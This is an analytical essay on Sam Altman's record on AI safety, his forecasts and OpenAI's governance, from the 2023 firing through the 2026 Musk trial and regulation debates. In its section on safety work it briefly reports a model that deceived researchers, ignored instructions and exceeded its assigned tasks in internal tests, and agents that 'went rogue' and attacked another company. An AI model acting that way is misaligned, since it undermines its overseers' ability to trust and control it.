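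Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about GPT-2's release. Nolan reports that he praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said none of the caution came from thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly. Altman's 2024 interview supports Brundage's point about iterative deployment. When Altman explained the approach to Fridman, he listed GPT-2 among the models that OpenAI had shown to the world instead of working in secret.

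The dispute affects what the policy requires. If the slow release of GPT-2 was an example of iterative deployment, the policy includes holding a model back when its dangers are uncertain. If the slow release was a mistake that iterative deployment corrected, caution seems to need justification. Brundage feared that the post set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

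### Safety work inside OpenAI

In 2023 Altman told Fridman that he wanted the degree of alignment to increase faster than capability. The February essay set a weaker condition, that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". Suppose capability improves by ten points a year for two years, while safety improves by two points in the first year and four in the second. The ratio doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, which meets the essay's condition, but it doesn't meet the one Altman gave Fridman because capability is still improving faster than safety.

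There is no agreed scale for measuring alignment or capability. Altman also said that the two overlap, since a model that follows instructions better is both easier to control and more useful. That may well be true, but it makes his condition harder to check, because a company could count the same improvement as progress on both.

In the 2024 interview, Altman said that safety would eventually be mostly what "the whole company" thought about, and that it could not be left to one team. His idea of safety included the theft of models and the effects on society and the economy, as well as technical alignment. OpenAI did have a team, called Superalignment, for the long-term dangers of superintelligence. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it, and the company had promised it 20% of its computing power.

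In May 2024, two months after the interview, both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August.

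A company can close a specialist team and still make safety everyone's job, and Altman's statement that GPT-4 had taken the whole company's thought suggests he meant it. But a team with its own leaders and budget can insist on work that brings in no money, while people who are also responsible for a product are under pressure to put that work off. The missing computing power is more damaging evidence, because OpenAI made a specific promise about it while the team still existed.

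OpenAI behaved differently in 2026. In mid-September, Altman told Fortune that the company should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible case that people could monitor and control the model and that it was aligned with their intentions. He also said OpenAI had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks later, news came out that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the New York Times also reported that the model had fallen short of safety standards.

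Cancelling the model is the best evidence that Altman meant his promise to change course. Gangwar writes that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so cancelling it had a commercial cost. The decision also put the burden of proof where Brundage wanted it. But the oil-company comparison still partly holds, because OpenAI became this strict only after its agents had attacked another company.

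The cancellation also shows a limit of iterative deployment. OpenAI found the deception through internal tests, without needing a public release. But when a company withholds its strongest models, society can adapt only to the weaker ones, and the next release may be a bigger leap. The caution Altman wanted in 2026 therefore partly conflicts with the gradual exposure he wanted in 2023.

### His forecasts

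Altman made several predictions in the interviews that people can now check, although he worded some of them loosely.

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AGI will probably need a big new idea beyond GPT (2023) | Partly right. Models that reason at length before answering were an important advance, but they are still language models. |
| Models will think longer about harder problems (2024) | Right. OpenAI was already working on better reasoning, so this was partly a plan. |
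| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3 (2024) | Unclear. He named no measure, and OpenAI released other models in between, which made the step look smaller. |
| Remarkable systems will exist by the end of the decade, possibly sooner (2024) | Right, and several years early, though "remarkable" is a vague standard. |

The second forecast is the clearest success. In 2024 Altman said that an AI should spend more computing power on proving Fermat's Last Theorem than on giving today's date. In his 2025 Senate testimony, he said OpenAI had shown how to make models more intelligent by using more computing power when they answer, as well as during training.

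In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Altman told Fortune that he had not expected this so soon. The system met the scientific-discovery test he set for superintelligence in 2023, which was to add significantly to human knowledge, but he never said that passing this test was enough to make a system a superintelligence.

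His 2024 test for AGI is broader because it requires faster discovery in the world as a whole. Mathematics is probably the easiest field in which to pass it, because a proof needs no laboratory. Altman told Fridman that an AGI might ask people to build a machine and make five measurements before answering a question about physics. In his testimony, he predicted that AI might bring a wave of breakthroughs in 2026 by designing experiments in fields such as climate and health. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence for that prediction, because people still have to carry out the experiments and wait for the results.

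## Who should control OpenAI and AGI

Altman's promises about safety matter more if someone can hold OpenAI to them. In 2023 he thought the company's own structure could keep it accountable. By 2024 the board had tried and failed to remove him, and he put more weight on governments, though what he wanted from them kept changing.

### The 2023 argument

When Fridman asked in 2023 whether power might corrupt him, Altman replied, "For sure." He added that "any version of one person is in control of this is really bad", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He neither had nor wanted special voting rights or control of the board. He thought decisions about AI, including who runs it, should become more democratic over time, but admitted that OpenAI had not worked out how.

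In the meantime he relied on the nonprofit's control and the profit cap, which he thought would let OpenAI refuse the shortcuts its rivals might take. He didn't think OpenAI had to beat them all, because he expected many groups to build AGIs and thought that was good. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said the board could fire him, a simpler safeguard that he thought was important.

Even in theory, a profit cap changes an investor's incentives only once returns approach the cap. Until then, someone hoping to turn $10 million into $1 billion has as much reason to hurry as an investor in any other company. Altman said OpenAI was "good at resisting pressure" and cited the years of mockery it had put up with for working on AGI. But investors can put more pressure on a company than critics can, because it needs their money.

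### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman and removed him and Brockman, the chairman, from the board. Brockman then quit the company. The four were Sutskever; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their oversight, but they gave no examples.

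The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Talks about Altman's return began on Saturday, but on Sunday the board replaced Murati with an outsider. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. On the night of 21 November the two sides announced a deal. Altman returned, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

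WilmerHale's review ended in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding does not settle the board's charge, because a chief executive can mislead directors without obliging them to fire him.

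### His account to Fridman

Altman gave Fridman his own account days after the review ended. He called the directors "well-meaning people on the whole" and suggested that they made poor decisions under time pressure. The board had shrunk from nine members to six over about a year, the remaining members could not agree on whom to add, and few of them had much board experience. He also blamed the board's structure, because most boards answer to shareholders, while a nonprofit's directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He wanted OpenAI's board to answer to the whole world, as far as was practical.

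Altman said that at times that weekend he thought the crisis would be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. He did not say why. One possible reason is that if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued building AGI without a nonprofit overseeing them.

In 2023 Altman described a board that investors could not overrule as one of OpenAI's advantages, but in 2024 he described much the same independence as a flaw. Both descriptions are fair, but he gave the second only after the board had used that independence to fire him.

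Fridman never asks Altman during this long exchange whether he had been candid with the board, so listeners hear why the directors might have been wrong but not what they had accused him of.

More than an hour later, Fridman asks whether Altman trusts himself with the power AGI would bring. Altman says no one person should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He then volunteers that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he calls "its own kind of governance failure". He insists he can defend what he did, but says it is now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say the board can just fire him.

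This concession seriously weakens the 2023 argument. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive matters most when he, the staff and the investors all oppose the decision, and it failed under those conditions. The profit cap did not prevent this failure. Employees were about to sell shares at a price valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion, so many had money as well as loyalty at stake.

The revolt can also be seen as a healthy check on the board. Fridman suggested that a board should not be too powerful either, and Altman agreed that a balance of power was good. But employees who can check the board this way could also overrule it when it fires a dangerous chief executive.

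Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had repeatedly patched its corporate structure until it looked "eyebrow-raising, to say the least". He said he would strongly discourage any start-up from beginning as a nonprofit and adding a for-profit arm later, and that OpenAI would have avoided that route too if it had known what was going to happen.

### The directors' account and the trial

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Taylor replied that, according to the review, the board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety.

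Sutskever gave a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, drawing heavily on material from Murati. He admitted relying on second-hand information and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, which supports part of what Altman told Fridman.

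After withdrawing his first lawsuit, Musk filed a new one in federal court in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The case reached trial in spring 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

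Sutskever said he signed the letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that employees rejected the board's charge, since at least one person who signed had made the charge himself. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, which makes a sudden mistake under pressure an unlikely explanation. The board probably acted hastily on concerns he had held for a long time.

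Altman denied the accusations on 12 May 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", but that he was "not trying to deceive the board". Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he doubted a lack of candour was the full reason for the firing, and that he said the directors asked him to come back the next morning. But he told Fridman that the two directors who telephoned him said they had not meant to destabilise things, so they may have wanted to rescue the company while still believing that he had misled them.

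According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he also testified that his terms for returning were the old board's departure and a "stable" new board that "would work with me". He told Fridman that the old board had suggested Summers, so he did not choose the new directors alone, but he did help decide who could fire him next time. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, noted that the board that appoints the chief executive now includes Altman, and asked whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman said. The other directors could outvote him, but four directors did that in 2023 and he returned.

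Altman used his principle about control against Musk, testifying that AGI should not be under one person's control "no matter how good their intents are". He recalled a "hair-raising" moment when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Sutskever also found Musk's push for control aggressive. But during the same negotiations in 2017, he and Brockman wrote that they did not trust Altman's judgments either and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

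Sutskever wrote the memo, former colleagues accused Altman under oath of dishonesty, and Altman made the old board's departure a condition of his return, all of which is now well documented. People dispute whether he meant to deceive anyone, whether the directors had other reasons for firing him, and how much safety concerns influenced their decision.

The verdict did not settle any of this. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The jury did not rule on his complaint that OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

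### The end of the profit cap

While the lawsuit was under way, OpenAI replaced the structure that Altman had praised in 2023. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California rejected that plan, and in October 2025 OpenAI completed a different one that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

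The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and that its safety committee can stop a product's release. On paper, the Foundation can still do what the old board did. But the terms gave it a year to have just two directors who were not also on the company's board. The rest can sit on both boards and so oversee themselves.

The Philadelphia Inquirer also quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The quick reversal of Altman's firing supports Weissman's case more than OpenAI's, although the firing itself looks like a counterexample. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer thought the public had suffered a "poignant loss" because the nonprofit no longer had exclusive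 control over AGI. But he credited the attorneys general with preventing a "flagrant misappropriation" and giving the nonprofit's mission legal priority.

OpenAI's for-profit restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27% of the company, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). These are ordinary shares, so if the company became ten times as valuable, the Foundation's stake would be worth about $1.3 trillion, and every other shareholder's stake would also grow tenfold. Under the old terms, once investors had reached their caps, all further profit would have gone to the nonprofit.

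At the trial, Altman defended the outcome by pointing to the charity's wealth. He said he did not believe anything else he could have done would have put much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit. That is a good answer to the accusation that he stole from a charity, but it does not show that the charity controls the company. In 2023 he had told Fridman that limited profit helped OpenAI resist competitive pressure. At the trial he testified that OpenAI removed the profit caps only after its leaders changed their minds about what it needed to remain competitive, so by his own account that pressure led OpenAI to drop the limit.

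### Rules from government

In 2024 Altman told Fridman that "no company should be making these decisions" and that governments needed to put "rules of the road" in place. He had already proposed some in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that government regulation would be "critical" and suggested a federal agency to license and audit AI models, especially those with dangerous capabilities (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). Licensing would have let a public body stop OpenAI even when its staff and investors wanted to go ahead.

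Critics suspected that Altman's call for licences was an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. An established company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up. Altman told Fridman that people such as the investor Marc Andreessen would accuse him of this, that it was not true, and that he was "willing to be misunderstood". He later stopped asking for licences, which counts against the accusation. But by then OpenAI's main competitors were large companies that could also afford licences, so OpenAI had less to gain from requiring them.

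Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. This time he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and he said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. His written statement says that AGI will not reach its full potential "unless it's safe", so Goldman was slightly unfair to note an absence of references to AI safety. But the safeguards in the statement are OpenAI's own testing and openness, and it does not propose a regulator.

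Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, accused him of an about-face. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025), Marcus called Altman "phenomenal at reading the room" and wrote that he told people what they wanted to hear. Marcus added that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was supporting regulation in Washington. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi described a "pivot to jingoism" and opposition to all meaningful regulation.

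Altman proposed licences, a form of advance government approval, in 2023 but called such approval disastrous in 2025. He may still have wanted national rules for the few most powerful models and light regulation for everything else throughout. The two hearings were also about different subjects, so different answers were to be expected, but neither point explains his reversal on licences.

Altman moved back towards regulation in 2026, but not towards licensing. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that would build on state safety laws. LeoDex's *Sam Altman pitches post-development AI regulation to Capitol Hill* describes mandatory tests for the most powerful models, but no advance approval. OpenAI wanted civilian scientists in the Commerce Department to oversee safety, but a White House order that week put the National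 Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks. Altman still publicly supported the order, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In late July, after OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, Altman supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, he had asked senators for regulation that did not slow the industry. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that in September he welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" and said he was excited by the idea of independent auditors.

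He did not want to wait for Congress, or for an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly.

Marcus's explanation fits the two Senate hearings better than September 2026. That month President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", so Altman was not telling the White House what it wanted to hear. He may have been speaking to other audiences, since the Democratic leader in the House was demanding urgent action, but the attack by OpenAI's own agents was also a good reason to change his mind.

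Altman was still somewhat wary of government regulation in a podcast covered by TechRadar, where he preferred liberty to the possibility of safety. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in October, as AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with Trump, which they can leave at any time, he said the world would have to accept some "bad things" being done with AI, though not catastrophic risks. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, two years after Altman told Fridman that no company should be making such decisions.
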